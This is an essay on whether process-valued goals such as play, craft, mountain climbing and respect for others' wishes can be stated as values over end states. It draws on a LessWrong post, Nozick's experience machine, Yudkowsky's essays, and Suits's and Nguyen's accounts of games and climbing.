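# Goals valued for the process: whether play, craft and respect for others' wishes can be stated as end states

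## The question, and the terms it needs

A process-valued goal is one that a person values at least partly for the activity of pursuing it, and not only for its result. People who play, practise a craft or climb mountains for pleasure often have goals of this kind. People who want to respect someone else's wishes often do too, though less obviously. Theories of ethics and rational choice tend to describe goals as results that an agent tries to bring about, and it is disputed whether such descriptions can capture process-valued goals.

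*An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*, posted in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and decision-making, states the doubt briefly. Its author thinks that consequentialism, by which he means roughly stating one's wishes as wishes for results, describes only some of what he wants. It fits making as much money as possible well, but it doesn't fit play, because when he plays with something he cares more about the process than the end result. It doesn't fit respecting other people's wishes either, because he doesn't know what end result he would be aiming for, though he can say what he is willing or unwilling to do.

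He also imagines someone who wants to climb a mountain, and a consequentialist who tries to help by working out which result she is after. The consequentialist offers to put her on the summit. She declines, so he offers her the feeling of having climbed it. When she declines that too, he is at a loss. The author calls this kind of search looking for "consequentialist permission". The climber has to find some result of the climb that would make it worthwhile before she may go. The author finds this a lot of work to license something she already wanted to do.

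That complaint is weaker than the post's title, because restating a wish as a wish for results may be tedious but still possible. In the discussion under the post, the author called it "a bit polemical" and said that he went back and forth on whether such restatements work. He later distinguished between caring about an action for itself, caring about its consequences, and caring that someone else be able to choose. He granted that all of these can be translated into a concern for consequences, but said that everything can just as well be translated into a concern for actions, and that neither translation seemed much better to him. He ended with "I'm not sure what is right". He had good reason to hesitate, because if the translation works in both directions, its existence cannot show which description fits the wish.

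The post also answers two objections. The first is that someone who values the doing might repeat the same activity over and over, like a character of the novelist Greg Egan who spends thousands of hours carving table legs and makes himself forget the last one so that he can enjoy the next. The author replies that goals about results become just as strange when taken that far. The second is that evolution gave people their wishes so that they would achieve things. The author replies that evolution produced wishes about doing and wishes about results in the same messy way, so their origin is no reason to favour either.

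A commenter thought the worry about circles was unfounded, since going round in circles is a waste only for someone who cares exclusively about the distant future. He gave an example from his own post, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, in which a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up eating, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. He behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer can't tell from his behaviour or from the pizza he ends up with whether he got what he wanted.

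### End states, histories and kinds of value

An end state is how the world is at one moment after the action is over, regardless of how it came about. The climber's end state is that she is on the summit at noon. A history, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions up to and including the end state. The climber's history is that she left the hut at four, backed off an icy gully, took the ridge instead and reached the summit at noon.

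This line differs from the everyday one between an action and its effects. The pleasure the climber feels halfway up is an effect of climbing, but it has passed by the time she is down, so a goal that includes it is about the history. This matters for a common reply to the post. Another commenter argued that he would drop a climb if he learned that he would enjoy an hour's run more, and concluded that the wish to climb is only a rough guide to what he would enjoy. Even if he is right, the enjoyment happens during the run, and someone who looked only at the world afterwards would miss it.

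The word "consequentialism" does not always separate goals about end states from goals about the process. Game theorists usually assign utilities to a game's "terminal histories", which are complete sequences of moves, so a utility can depend on every move. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* (2025) treats this practice as a strong form of consequentialism.

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the value it has because of what it leads to. If a climber carries a loaded pack up a local hill to get fit, the walk has instrumental value. If asked why she wants to be fit, she will mention the climb she is training for, and if asked why she wants to do that climb, she may say only that it is worth doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces value that does not derive from anything else with a similar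 chain of questions, which has to stop at something that "just is" good. This argument does not require the stopping place to be a state that comes after the action.

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has because of its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, count the relations among a thing's parts as internal properties, so those of a climb include the way an easy start leads to a hard middle. They argue that some things have final value that is not intrinsic. An original painting may matter for its own sake because it is the original and not a copy, and a dress may matter for its own sake because Princess Diana owned it. A first ascent seems to be a similar case. The climber may prize it for its own sake because nobody had been up there before, which is a fact about other people.

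Christine Korsgaard's 1983 paper *Two distinctions in goodness* separates the contrast between final and instrumental value from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value. Many writers still use "intrinsic" for both final and intrinsic value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows this usage out of respect for tradition but warns readers about it. "Final" is the safer word for activities, since much of what people value in them is relational, such as the climber having done it herself or an old friend having been on the rope. A thing can also have both final and instrumental value. Korsgaard mentions luxurious instruments, which people value for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. A beautifully made ice axe would be an example, and a climb that keeps someone fit might be another.

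Philosophers define consequentialism as the view that what one ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes of one's options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists what this leaves out: the circumstances, the intrinsic nature of the act, and anything that happened before it. Suppose the climber promised her partner to turn round at two o'clock. For a classic utilitarian, if she does wrong by pressing on, the wrong lies in what follows, such as her partner's fright and loss of trust. The promise itself carries no weight. This is a doctrine about right and wrong. The LessWrong author is describing something looser, people who naturally form wishes about consequences, and one can hold either position without the other.

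### When a value on histories fits on end states

Take all the histories under consideration, and write e(h) for the end state in which a history h finishes. Let v(h) be the value of that history to the person. To restate v on end states is to find a function u, which looks at end states only, such that

v(h) = u(e(h)) for every history h.

Such a u exists if and only if any two histories with the same end state have equal value. If u exists, two histories that both end in state s each have the value u(s), so their values are equal. Conversely, if histories with the same end state always have equal value, we can define u(s) as the value shared by all histories that end in s.

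One commenter on the post drew a comparison with physics, where some quantities depend only on where a path ends and others depend on the path itself. Two walkers who start at the same hut and reach the same summit gain the same height, but they may walk different distances. The question is whether goals valued for the process depend only on the end state, like height gained, or also on how it was reached, like distance walked.

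Here is a climber with three options:

| Option | Where she ends up | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Climb to the summit | Summit | 10 |
| Stay home | Home | 3 |
| Fly to the summit by helicopter | Summit | 1 |

The condition fails because u(summit) would have to equal both 10 and 1. Ranking the final locations without assigning numbers doesn't help. She prefers climbing to staying home and staying home to flying, but climbing and flying both end at the summit, so the summit would have to rank both above and below home.

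The failure is sometimes milder. If the flight is worth 5 to her instead of 1, she prefers climbing to flying, and flying to staying home. A ranking that puts the summit above home then reverses none of her preferences, but it leaves out her preference for climbing over flying. If there is no helicopter, the restatement is exact, with the summit worth 10 and home worth 3. Many goals may look like goals about end states only because there is one usual way of reaching the end state, and nobody has had to choose between that way and another.

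Location is also an incomplete description of an end state. At noon the climber who walked has tired legs and the one who flew does not. If the description includes the state of their legs, the condition holds again, with 10 for the summit on tired legs, 3 for home and 1 for the summit on fresh legs. (One could also count the climb itself as a consequence, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* does with actions in general, but that means valuing histories.) So for any process-valued goal, the formal condition leaves open how much the end state must include before the condition holds, and whether the resulting goal is still the one the person had.

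### Three tests of loss

A restated goal can fail to keep the original's choices, reasons or guidance. It keeps the choices if it ranks the person's options as the original did. It keeps the reasons if it explains her preferences in the same way. It keeps the guidance if she, or someone acting for her, can use it to decide what to do.

The ranking with tired legs preserves all her choices among the three options, but for the wrong reason, because she doesn't climb to get tired legs. The mistake is harmless with those three options, but a new option can expose it. Suppose the helicopter company starts to offer an injection that tires the legs. The flight with the injection now scores 10 under the restated goal, and she still doesn't want it.

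Real disputes about reasons are harder than this, because the proposed substitutes are things that climbers do care about. One reader of the LessWrong post listed what a climb brings: new ties to people, stories to tell at parties, a fitter body, a changed picture of oneself. The author answered that the wish may be about climbing the mountain, "just like it says", and that the benefits are part of how the wish came about. Deciding between these two views would require cases in which people can have the climb without the benefits, or the benefits without the climb. Choices between ordinary weekends won't decide it, since an ordinary climb brings all of these benefits.

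A goal stated as an end state can guide someone's actions even if it doesn't correctly predict her choices. A climber can use the goal "get to the summit" to decide which fork to take, and her partner can use it when reading the map. But it doesn't fully describe what she wants, because she would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit in order to climb there herself.

A goal can also rank her three options correctly, and for the right reason, but be too vague to follow as an instruction. One such goal is that, by the end of the day, she has climbed the mountain in a way she would count as climbing it. If she hires a guide and gives him that sentence as his instructions, he can't tell whether to carry her pack, fix a rope on the steep part, or tell her how to do the hard move. All of that depends on what she counts as climbing, so he would have to ask her.

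A consequentialist may reply that the principle isn't meant to guide decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most consequentialists present it as a criterion of what is right. Similarly, total return is the criterion of a good investment, but the best procedure for choosing one may be to buy an index fund. This is a fair defence of a criterion that nobody consults while deciding. But the investor can check her return afterwards and change her procedure if it was poor, so the criterion still guides her indirectly. The mountain guide has no such figure to check back at the hut, and has to ask the person he guided whether he helped too much.

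## Thought experiments that replace the activity with its result

We can find out what someone values in an activity by offering her part of it without the rest. In *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*, the consequentialist offers the climber first the summit and then the feeling of having climbed. A commenter on the post mentioned a third substitute, a false memory of the climb. Each substitute leaves out something different, so we learn something different from each refusal.

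The flight to the summit gives the climber the place and the view, but not the moves, the effort, the pleasure on the way up, the skill she would have gained or the memory of the ridge. Her refusal therefore shows only that she wanted something besides being at the top. She may have wanted exercise, which a treadmill would also provide. Some people do want only to be at the top. Another commenter said that he did at the age of twelve, though he now hikes for exercise, company and a look at nature.

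A person could be given the satisfaction a climber feels in the evening after a climb, without having climbed the mountain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong, describes a similar case in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky told him that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real discovery couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

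Yudkowsky argues that an act can make someone happier without happiness being the only reason for it. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he will feel less pain, but that may not be his main reason for taking it. Reducing all value to happiness would require showing that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any decision, which he thinks is hard to do. A commenter replied that if Yudkowsky values discovery, valuing it must make him happy, but admitted that this makes happiness the final reason by definition and not by evidence. On that definition, Yudkowsky is pursuing happiness even when he refuses the pill, so "happiness" no longer means the feeling the pill would produce.

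Another commenter doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would look for an accomplishment behind the joy and find none. If so, people might refuse the pill only because the joy would be hollow. The false memory removes this problem. The climber wakes up satisfied and sure that she climbed the ridge yesterday, and she can find nothing in her own mind that contradicts this.

If she refuses the false memory, it is probably because it would be false. It would be false because she didn't climb yesterday, not because of anything about her brain or the mountain today, so someone who minds its falsity already cares about the history. She might also dislike false beliefs on any subject. To rule that out, we can offer her a choice between climbing and then remembering a day at the office, and spending the day at the office and then remembering a climb. Both options leave her with one false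 memory, so if she chooses the climb, a general dislike of false beliefs can't be the reason. The pleasure of climbing still could be, so the next substitute has to supply that pleasure too.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached and believes that everything is really happening. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and spend a few minutes or hours outside the tank between programmes. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

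The machine could give the climber the cold rock, the fright in the gully and the relief on top. It therefore offers the experience of the whole climb, not just the feeling at the end of having climbed. Nozick still expects people to refuse it, a prediction that survey researchers have since tested, and he gives three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and sometimes we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or anything else. Third, the machine confines us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

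Nozick then imagines further machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns you into the sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine produces in the world any result you would have produced. The transformation machine would make the climber bold and able, and the result machine would put her boot prints on the ridge and her name in the summit book. Nozick is still disturbed that the machines live our lives for us. He suggests that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

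This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list of things eliminated being complete, and Nozick rightly hedges with "perhaps". He also asks why we want to do things rather than just experience doing them, and leaves the question open. An argument against the view that only feelings matter can succeed without an answer, as long as people would refuse and their refusal isn't a mistake.

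In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick goes further, saying that a connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it. Refusing the machine can't establish this, since it shows only what the person refusing wants. He also limits the case to spending one's whole life on the machine, and allows that its pleasures might be quite acceptable in small doses, so his argument doesn't require every activity to be real. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who values having actually solved hard problems, said that when he plays a shooting game he would rather his enemies did not feel realistic pain.

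### When the result matters more

Yudkowsky thinks full value often requires both an experience and something real that the experience is about. He wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room that nobody saw into. He also wouldn't enter a convincing simulated world, even if he could take a pill to forget doing so. When he compares futures, he also considers whether people got there by their own efforts, and he says a hidden puppet master can change his valuation of "an otherwise fixed outcome", which means he values a future's history as well as its end state.

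In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between valuing 3D states, which are end states, and valuing 4D states, which are histories. He gets there by imagining computer games with helper programs that take over whenever the player gets stuck. If the point of playing is to collect gold and experience points, it would be simpler to make the game easy, and simplest to show the player a permanent "YOU WIN" screen. But in a running race, he thinks it matters that the other runners are real, that you could lose, and that you run with your own skill and willpower.

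Yudkowsky thinks that for some goals the result matters more than the process. Suppose you have worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, learning new skills and making friends along the way, and an alien superintelligence offers you a cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says you should take it, since the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you might have had in solving the problem. One can test anyone's goal the same way, by offering them the result immediately and seeing whether they are relieved or disappointed. Their reaction shows whether they value the result or the process more, but it doesn't show that they place no value on the other, since a researcher who buys the cure may still be sorry not to have found it.

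A commenter on *High Challenge* saw no real difference between the two kinds of valuation, because the brain stores memories physically, which makes them part of the 3D state. This argument holds as long as memories are accurate. Once someone can implant a memory, a day on the ridge and a day in the clinic can leave a person with the same brain, and no one can tell from the 3D state which of them happened.

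### Giving someone else only the end state

In the examples so far, the person with the goal could reject bad substitutes. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a device receives only a description of the end state. You are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. You have an Outcome Pump, which contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. You can't tell it in English what you want, so you show it a photograph of your mother and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

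Yudkowsky gives a rule for the pump's odds. If it resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, let P(h) be the chance of a history h without the pump, d(h) your mother's final distance from the centre in that history, and r(d) the chance of a reset at that distance. The chance of h with the pump is then proportional to

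P(h) × (1 − r(d(h))).

Two histories that leave your mother at the same distance have the same second factor, so the pump doesn't change their relative odds. If an explosion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying her that far, and a passer-by had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the explosion is still ten times as likely with the pump switched on. The most likely route stays the most likely because the pump has no information about routes, not because it is hostile to her.

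Most of what goes wrong in the story comes from describing the end state badly, though, not from caring about the route. Whether the mother ends up dead, burned or traumatised is part of the end state, so you could repair much of the wish by adding that she should end up alive, well and calm. Among many other questions, Yudkowsky asks: if a convicted murderer dies so that she can live, does it matter whether he died trying to save her out of the goodness of his heart? This question does concern the route, because she is safe and he is dead either way.

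A climber who set the pump to leave her on the summit at noon with tired legs would risk this second kind of trouble. She might be lost in the forest all morning until a rescue helicopter picked her up and set her down on the summit. Yudkowsky says that patching a wish against every such case turns it into a giant table of your judgments about every possible path through time, and that the only safe genie is one that shares all your criteria. In 2024 he added a note that the example isn't about an AI, and that its point is how much information it takes to specify human values. The story is good evidence that a short description of an end state can't guide a powerful helper, but it doesn't show that a long enough description would fail.

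### Going in circles

The LessWrong post illustrated the worry about going in circles with Peer, a character who carves table legs and forgets them. He comes from Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a novel about people who live on as software copies. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Complex Novelty* (2008), however, Peer keeps count of the legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Supervisory software, which Egan calls an exoself, gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Earlier ones included writing more than three hundred comic operas and studying the brain for sixty-seven years. Peer does edit himself elsewhere in the novel. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, describes him adopting a series of invented pasts and becoming a succession of people connected by "the faintest thread of memory".

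Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, uses the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, though it rolled back down each time. Taylor takes this as a picture of meaningless existence, because nothing comes of the work. The work would have a point if Sisyphus rolled up many stones that stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple. In a second variation, the stones still roll back down, but the gods give Sisyphus a compulsive desire to roll them, so he gets exactly what he wants without any change in what happens on the hill.

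Taylor first says that Sisyphus's life would gain no meaning if the gods made him want to roll stones. He later changes his mind, after imagining that Sisyphus has finished building a temple from the stones and has nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, which he thinks would be infinite boredom. He concludes that the builders of past civilisations found meaning in building rather than in what they built, and that for birds migrating across the globe "it is the doing that counts".

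Taylor's comparison isn't quite fair, because the gods made the stone-rolling Sisyphus enjoy his situation and did nothing for the one who built the temple. If they had given the temple builder a compulsive desire to gaze at temples, he would never have been bored. The case shows that a finished result doesn't guarantee a good life afterwards, but not that rolling stones is better than contented gazing.

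The earlier reply that circling is bad only for someone who cares exclusively about the distant future is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a circular walk brings a walker back to her door exactly as she left it. If she values only end states, no laps, one lap and a hundred laps score the same, so she should stay at home if a lap has any downside. If she values histories, she can count the laps, and she doesn't have to count them equally. If the first lap is worth 8 to her, each later lap is worth half the one before, and the time each takes is worth 1, she will walk three laps, be indifferent about a fourth and then stop. So someone can value walking for its own sake without having to walk for ever.

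If the later laps are worth less because she gets bored, wiping her memory after each one makes the next worth 8 again, and she has no reason to stop. But if they are worth less because she wants a varied life, wiping her memory changes nothing, since the earlier laps still happened. A commenter on *High Challenge* recalled an episode in which Peer builds an experience that returns him to exactly the mental state he started from. Peer realises that he could keep it running for ever or, with no loss, run it once and shut down. He is right that nothing would be lost only if repeating the experience adds nothing, and a person who cares about the process could still think either that it does or that it doesn't.

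So the reply is correct about consistency, but its "only" is too strong. Yudkowsky wants valuations over 4D states, and he still finds the table legs horrifying. He objects that leg number 162,329 teaches Peer nothing that the others hadn't, and that a mind which changes so little is hardly experiencing time. One reader answered that people can enjoy making things without justifying the educational value of every action. Both are judging the process, but they disagree about what makes a process good. Taylor later held, in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. By that standard, the life of a Sisyphus with a compulsion to roll stones would presumably not be meaningful, however much he enjoyed it.

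### Building cases that match

Like the temple example, Nozick's comparison of two lives contains an unintended difference. He observes that most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness, even if the total were the same. This preference is evidence against the view that only the total counts, but it can't show that the route matters apart from the ending, because the rising life also ends happier. Testing that would require comparing lives with the same total and the same ending, such as those with happiness levels of 2, 4, 6, 5 and 6, 4, 2, 5, where the preference is less obvious.

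The experience machine has several such differences. A reader may refuse it because she pictures her muscles wasting in the tank, doubts that the machine will keep working, or doesn't want to lose her skills. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* doesn't settle what the refusal is supposed to prove. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), a chapter on the thought experiment, suggests that the passage may work as a kind of Rorschach test, in which different readers find different arguments.

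A better test would hold skill, memory and health constant. Here are four ways for the climber to spend a morning:

| | She makes the moves | A machine makes the moves |
|---|---|---|
| On the ridge | She climbs it | A motorised suit works her limbs up the rock |
| In a hangar | A simulator responds to each move | A simulator plays back a recorded climb |

In all four, she feels the same things in the same order and believes that she is climbing the ridge by her own efforts. By noon she is on the summit, with the same tired legs, new skill and memories. If she spent the morning in the hangar, staff moved her to the summit without her noticing. She agreed to the arrangement beforehand and took a pill to forget it, so nobody has tricked her.

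If she prefers to climb the ridge herself, neither her bodily condition at noon nor her feelings during the morning can explain why. The table also separates two of Nozick's reasons. Someone who wants to do things herself will prefer the left-hand column, and someone who wants contact with the real mountain will prefer the top row. A keen player of simulations might be happy with any case in the left-hand column, while the climber probably wants both to do the climbing herself and to be on the real mountain.

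The end states don't match exactly, because a suit or a simulator uses electricity and the staff remember what they did. A determined defender of end states could say that the person choosing prefers a world at noon without those traces. This would predict her choices correctly but give the wrong reason for them, since she doesn't care about the electricity. The same problem arose with the tired legs in the earlier helicopter case.

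People can also imagine such cases only so well, and a reader may accept that the simulator is perfect yet still distrust it. In a later book, Nozick gives an example that needs no technology. A person takes pride in his art and his family, never learning that the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however happy it felt. This example avoids the tank, but its cruelty and betrayal might explain some of the reaction. The four mornings involve no betrayal but require science fiction. Because the two examples have different faults, a reader who reacts the same way to both has better evidence than either could give alone.

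If the refusals persist under this kind of matching, they count against the view that only the final state has value, and against the view that only feelings do, whether at the end or along the way. They don't count against a consequentialist who assigns value to whole histories. The commenter who brought up the false memory made this point about the climber. He saw nothing unconsequentialist in wanting to climb the mountain the old-fashioned way, and said that being put on the summit or given a feeling or a false memory doesn't fulfil that wish. No single refusal could count against this kind of consequentialist, because the climb and its substitute are different histories, and the climb can always be given the higher value.

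## Play and games: taking up a goal in order to pursue it

Games are everyday cases in which a result is worth little without the activity that leads to it. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there. The rule against carrying it doesn't make anyone safer or save money, yet golfers would object if someone abolished it. Games therefore offer evidence about process-valued goals that doesn't depend on imaginary machines.

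The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known analysis of games. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) defined a game by four elements: a goal, the means of reaching it, rules and an attitude. In his book *The Grasshopper* (1978), he answered Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that no single definition covers everything people call a game.

### Suits's definition

According to Suits, a long-distance runner could truthfully say that he wants to take part in the race, to win it, or to cross the finish line ahead of the others. These aims differ, since a runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first without winning, and one who comes last has still taken part. Suits calls crossing the line first the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game, because one can describe it without mentioning the game. A climber's prelusory goal is to be at the top. A prelusory goal is an end state,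 a "specific achievable state of affairs" whose description leaves out how anyone is to bring it about. Winning isn't an end state, because whether a runner has won depends on how he got to the line.

The lusory means are the ones a player may use to reach that goal. A boxer could keep his opponent on the floor for a count of ten by shooting him, but he wouldn't have won the match. Constitutive rules narrow the means by forbidding the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. Suits distinguishes them from rules of skill, such as keeping your eye on the ball. Someone who breaks a rule of skill plays badly, while someone who breaks a constitutive rule isn't playing at all. The inventor of a game must forbid some means, or there is no game, but not so many that nobody can play, as in a race where the runners must stay on the track but the finish line is off it.

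The remaining element explains why anyone would accept such rules. The infield is safe to cross, so the runner keeps off it only because there is a rule, which would be a poor reason in ordinary life. Suits illustrates this with a traveller called Smith, who wants to get from A to C for a concert and learns that he may not go through B. He asks another traveller, Jones, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular interest in being at C. His goal is to get from A to C without going through B, and to do it before Robinson does. Abolishing the rule would help Smith but take away the race Jones wants to run. Jones has what Suits calls the lusory attitude, which means accepting the rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place. Suits summarises his whole definition by saying that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary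 obstacles".

Boulderers, who climb short rocks without a rope, regularly meet people like Smith. *C. Thi Nguyen on what drives him up a wall*, an essay by a philosopher who climbs, describes how a child will run up the path behind the boulder, look down at the people struggling on its steep side, and tell them they have missed the easy way.

### The rules of climbing

The American climber Lito Tejada-Flores described his sport in similar terms before *The Grasshopper* appeared. In *Games Climbers Play* (1967), he argues that climbing is a family of games, each with its own terrain and its own list of "don'ts". Bouldering has the most rules, because boulders are easy to get up by other means. Using a ladder on a boulder at Fontainebleau would be absurd, but using one to bridge a crevasse in the Khumbu Icefall is reasonable, because Everest is so hard that a ladder doesn't make success nearly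 certain. The rules work like a handicap, keeping the outcome in doubt and protecting the climber's sense of personal accomplishment from "merely technological victory".

Tejada-Flores lists seven such games, ranging from bouldering through cliffs and big walls to alpine routes and finally the large expedition. On alpine routes, cold and falling rock provide much of the difficulty that rules provide in other games. On an expedition almost nothing is against the rules, and he mentions that some had begun to use aeroplanes and helicopters.

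This is awkward for Suits, because if the mountain is hard enough to need no rules, an expedition that uses the best means it has seems not to be a game. *The Grasshopper* raises the objection itself, with Edmund Hillary on Everest as the example. Suits replies by imagining that Hillary reaches the summit and meets a stranger who came up the other side by escalator. Hillary picks another mountain, Mount Invincible, but cancels the trip when he hears that the stranger has been there by helicopter. Hillary finally climbs Mount Impossible, which has no escalator and nowhere to land. Suits sees no difference in principle between refusing to use the escalator on Everest and refusing to climb Everest because it has one.

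The escalator example, like the helicopter example earlier, separates wanting to be at the summit from wanting to climb to it. But the reply works only for people who would refuse the easier way. A surveyor who needed to be on the summit would gladly take the escalator, so when two people climb on the same rope and make the same moves, one may be playing a game while the other is not.

The history of climbing rules is consistent with this. Tejada-Flores reports that after the best Yosemite climbers showed they could climb the biggest walls without first fixing ropes to the ground, others adopted this as a basic rule. He expected the rules of every climbing game to grow stricter as equipment improved. People who wanted only to reach the top would be unlikely to give up a method that already worked, so the change in the rules shows that climbers also valued something else, though that may have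 been prestige rather than the climbing itself.

### Trying to win without valuing the win

Nguyen's *Games* (2020) builds on Suits by separating the goal of a game from the player's purpose in playing it. In a party game, the goal may be to guess the most words and the purpose to have fun with friends. A player who wins but makes everyone else miserable by being too competitive achieves the goal but not the purpose. In what Nguyen calls achievement play, someone plays to win, either for the win itself or for the money that comes with it. In striving play, someone takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, though she may want the struggle for the sake of something else. A marathon runner who wants to get fit is a striving player, because she can finish last and still get fitter.

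Suppose our climber wants an absorbing morning's struggle and doesn't care whether she ends up on the summit. She can't just struggle, because a struggle has to be towards something. An overhang is an obstacle only if she is trying to get up. Pretending to try won't work either, because she would sit back on the rope as soon as her arms hurt, and the absorption comes from hanging on. So she has to want to reach the top enough to choose each foothold for that purpose. But she has taken up this goal for the sake of the morning's struggle, so she has what she wanted even if she falls off the last move and goes home.

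Nguyen offers several pieces of evidence that people take up goals in order to pursue them. In one example, he tries as hard as he can to beat his wife at racquetball, but he would turn down free lessons that put him far ahead of her, because the matches would stop being fun. This example is weaker than it looks, since someone who valued only hard-won victories might also refuse lessons that made winning easy.

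His better evidence comes from what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if you try to win, although the fun part is failing. In Telephone, players whisper a message round a circle and laugh at what comes out. They have to try to pass it on correctly, because if they garbled it on purpose there would be no failure to laugh at, but they would be disappointed if they succeeded. Someone who cared only about success would have no reason to play.

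Nguyen's third example is *Sign*, a silent role-playing game based on the deaf children in Nicaragua who invented their own sign language. Each player has a private truth to communicate, such as a fear of becoming like their parents, and the group has to invent the signs. Nguyen added a rule that nobody ever reveals what their truth was, and his players agree that it improves the game. This shows only that they don't need to know whether they succeeded. A person might want to be understood even if they never find out whether they were, just as Nozick's deceived artist wanted real admiration whether or not he could detect its absence. But people who cared much about success would be unlikely to welcome a rule that hides it.

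### Can a player steer by the struggle?

A defender of end states could say that the striving player has an ordinary goal, which is to have had a good struggle by the time she stops. That wording refers to the past, so it describes an end state only if the facts about an end state include how it came about. Leaving that aside, the description does well on two of the three tests. It predicts that she will look for an evenly matched opponent and refuse the lessons, and it gives her own reason for playing. It has more difficulty with the third test, which is whether she can use this goal during the game.

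Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to lose, the boy slipped him some money so that he could keep beating him. In a game with no time limit, a player whose goal during play was the struggle itself would have a reason to do something similar. Suppose a chess player can checkmate on move 30, or toy with her opponent and checkmate on move 40. If she wants as many moves of play as possible, she should wait until move 40.

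She might answer that toying with someone isn't a good struggle, and count only the moves on which she is trying to win as soon as she can. If she wins on move 30, she has made 30 such moves. If she waits, she makes 29, then ten that don't count, then the checkmate, so the total is still 30 and the corrected goal gives her no reason to delay. But the corrected goal avoids the mistake only by mentioning the goal of winning. To find out which move would contribute to a good struggle, she has to ask which move would win, and thinking about the struggle then only distracts her from the board.

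Some purposes, of which relaxation is the usual example, are also harder to achieve for someone who keeps them in mind. *The opacity of play* (Nguyen, 2021) argues that absorption in a game can be like this, so that a player gets it only by putting her larger purpose out of her mind for a while. Some philosophers objected that real players are rarely so single-minded. Stephanie Patridge pointed out that good company requires players to adjust as they go. If a newcomer makes a ruinous mistake on her first turn, a decent player ignores it, and someone wholly absorbed in winning would have no reason to. Nguyen replies that players flicker in and out of absorption. They spend most of the game absorbed, occasionally check how everyone is doing, perhaps give themselves a handicap, and go back to playing hard.

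Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that a player's temporary goal is usually as separate from her larger purposes as Nguyen claims. In Camp's experience, skilled and engaged players often notice the people around them throughout a game, and what they notice affects which moves attract them. She also sets out a simpler theory, on which the striving player only pretends to care about winning, much as a theatregoer with a racing heart is not really afraid. She doesn't accept this theory, but she thinks its defenders and Nguyen agree on so much of what players do and feel that it is unclear what could settle the dispute. On either theory, the player has to choose her moves as someone who wanted to win would.

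A player can aim for the struggle itself when she chooses a game, decides whether to take a handicap, or decides when to stop, but not when she chooses each move. Other people can often aim for it more than she can. Someone who sets routes at a climbing wall can think about the climbers' struggle all day, moving a hold a few centimetres because the old position made the route dull. Her opponent at chess can aim for it before the game by agreeing to start without a rook. If he starts losing on purpose halfway through, she wins but no longer has to struggle.

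Being able to step back from a game matters for reasons besides manners. Suits imagines a racing driver, Mario, who runs over a child on the track because the rules would disqualify him for swerving off it. Suits argues that Mario is still playing, because he has kept to the permitted means of reaching the finish line. The rules don't limit what a person may do in order to go on playing, so that limit has to come from outside the game. For this reason, Tejada-Flores (1990), in *Alpinism as Humanism*, came to think that he had made climbing look too pure. He recalls a friend who could have left an exhausted partner near the top of Mont Blanc in a storm and got down safely, but who stayed, and both men died. Tejada-Flores calls the climb a failure that was really a success, and he isn't judging it by the rules of any climbing game.

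### When the score outlasts the game

A score makes the temporary goal more precise. In Nguyen's example of a board game with green tokens, players who had no interest in the tokens beforehand may work hard to get them for an hour, then put them back in a bag and forget about them. His book *The Score* (2026) describes what happens when people keep caring about a score after the game ends. In an excerpt from the book, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, he explains that climbers agree on a difficulty grade for each route, and that a climber's hardest grade serves as a kind of score.

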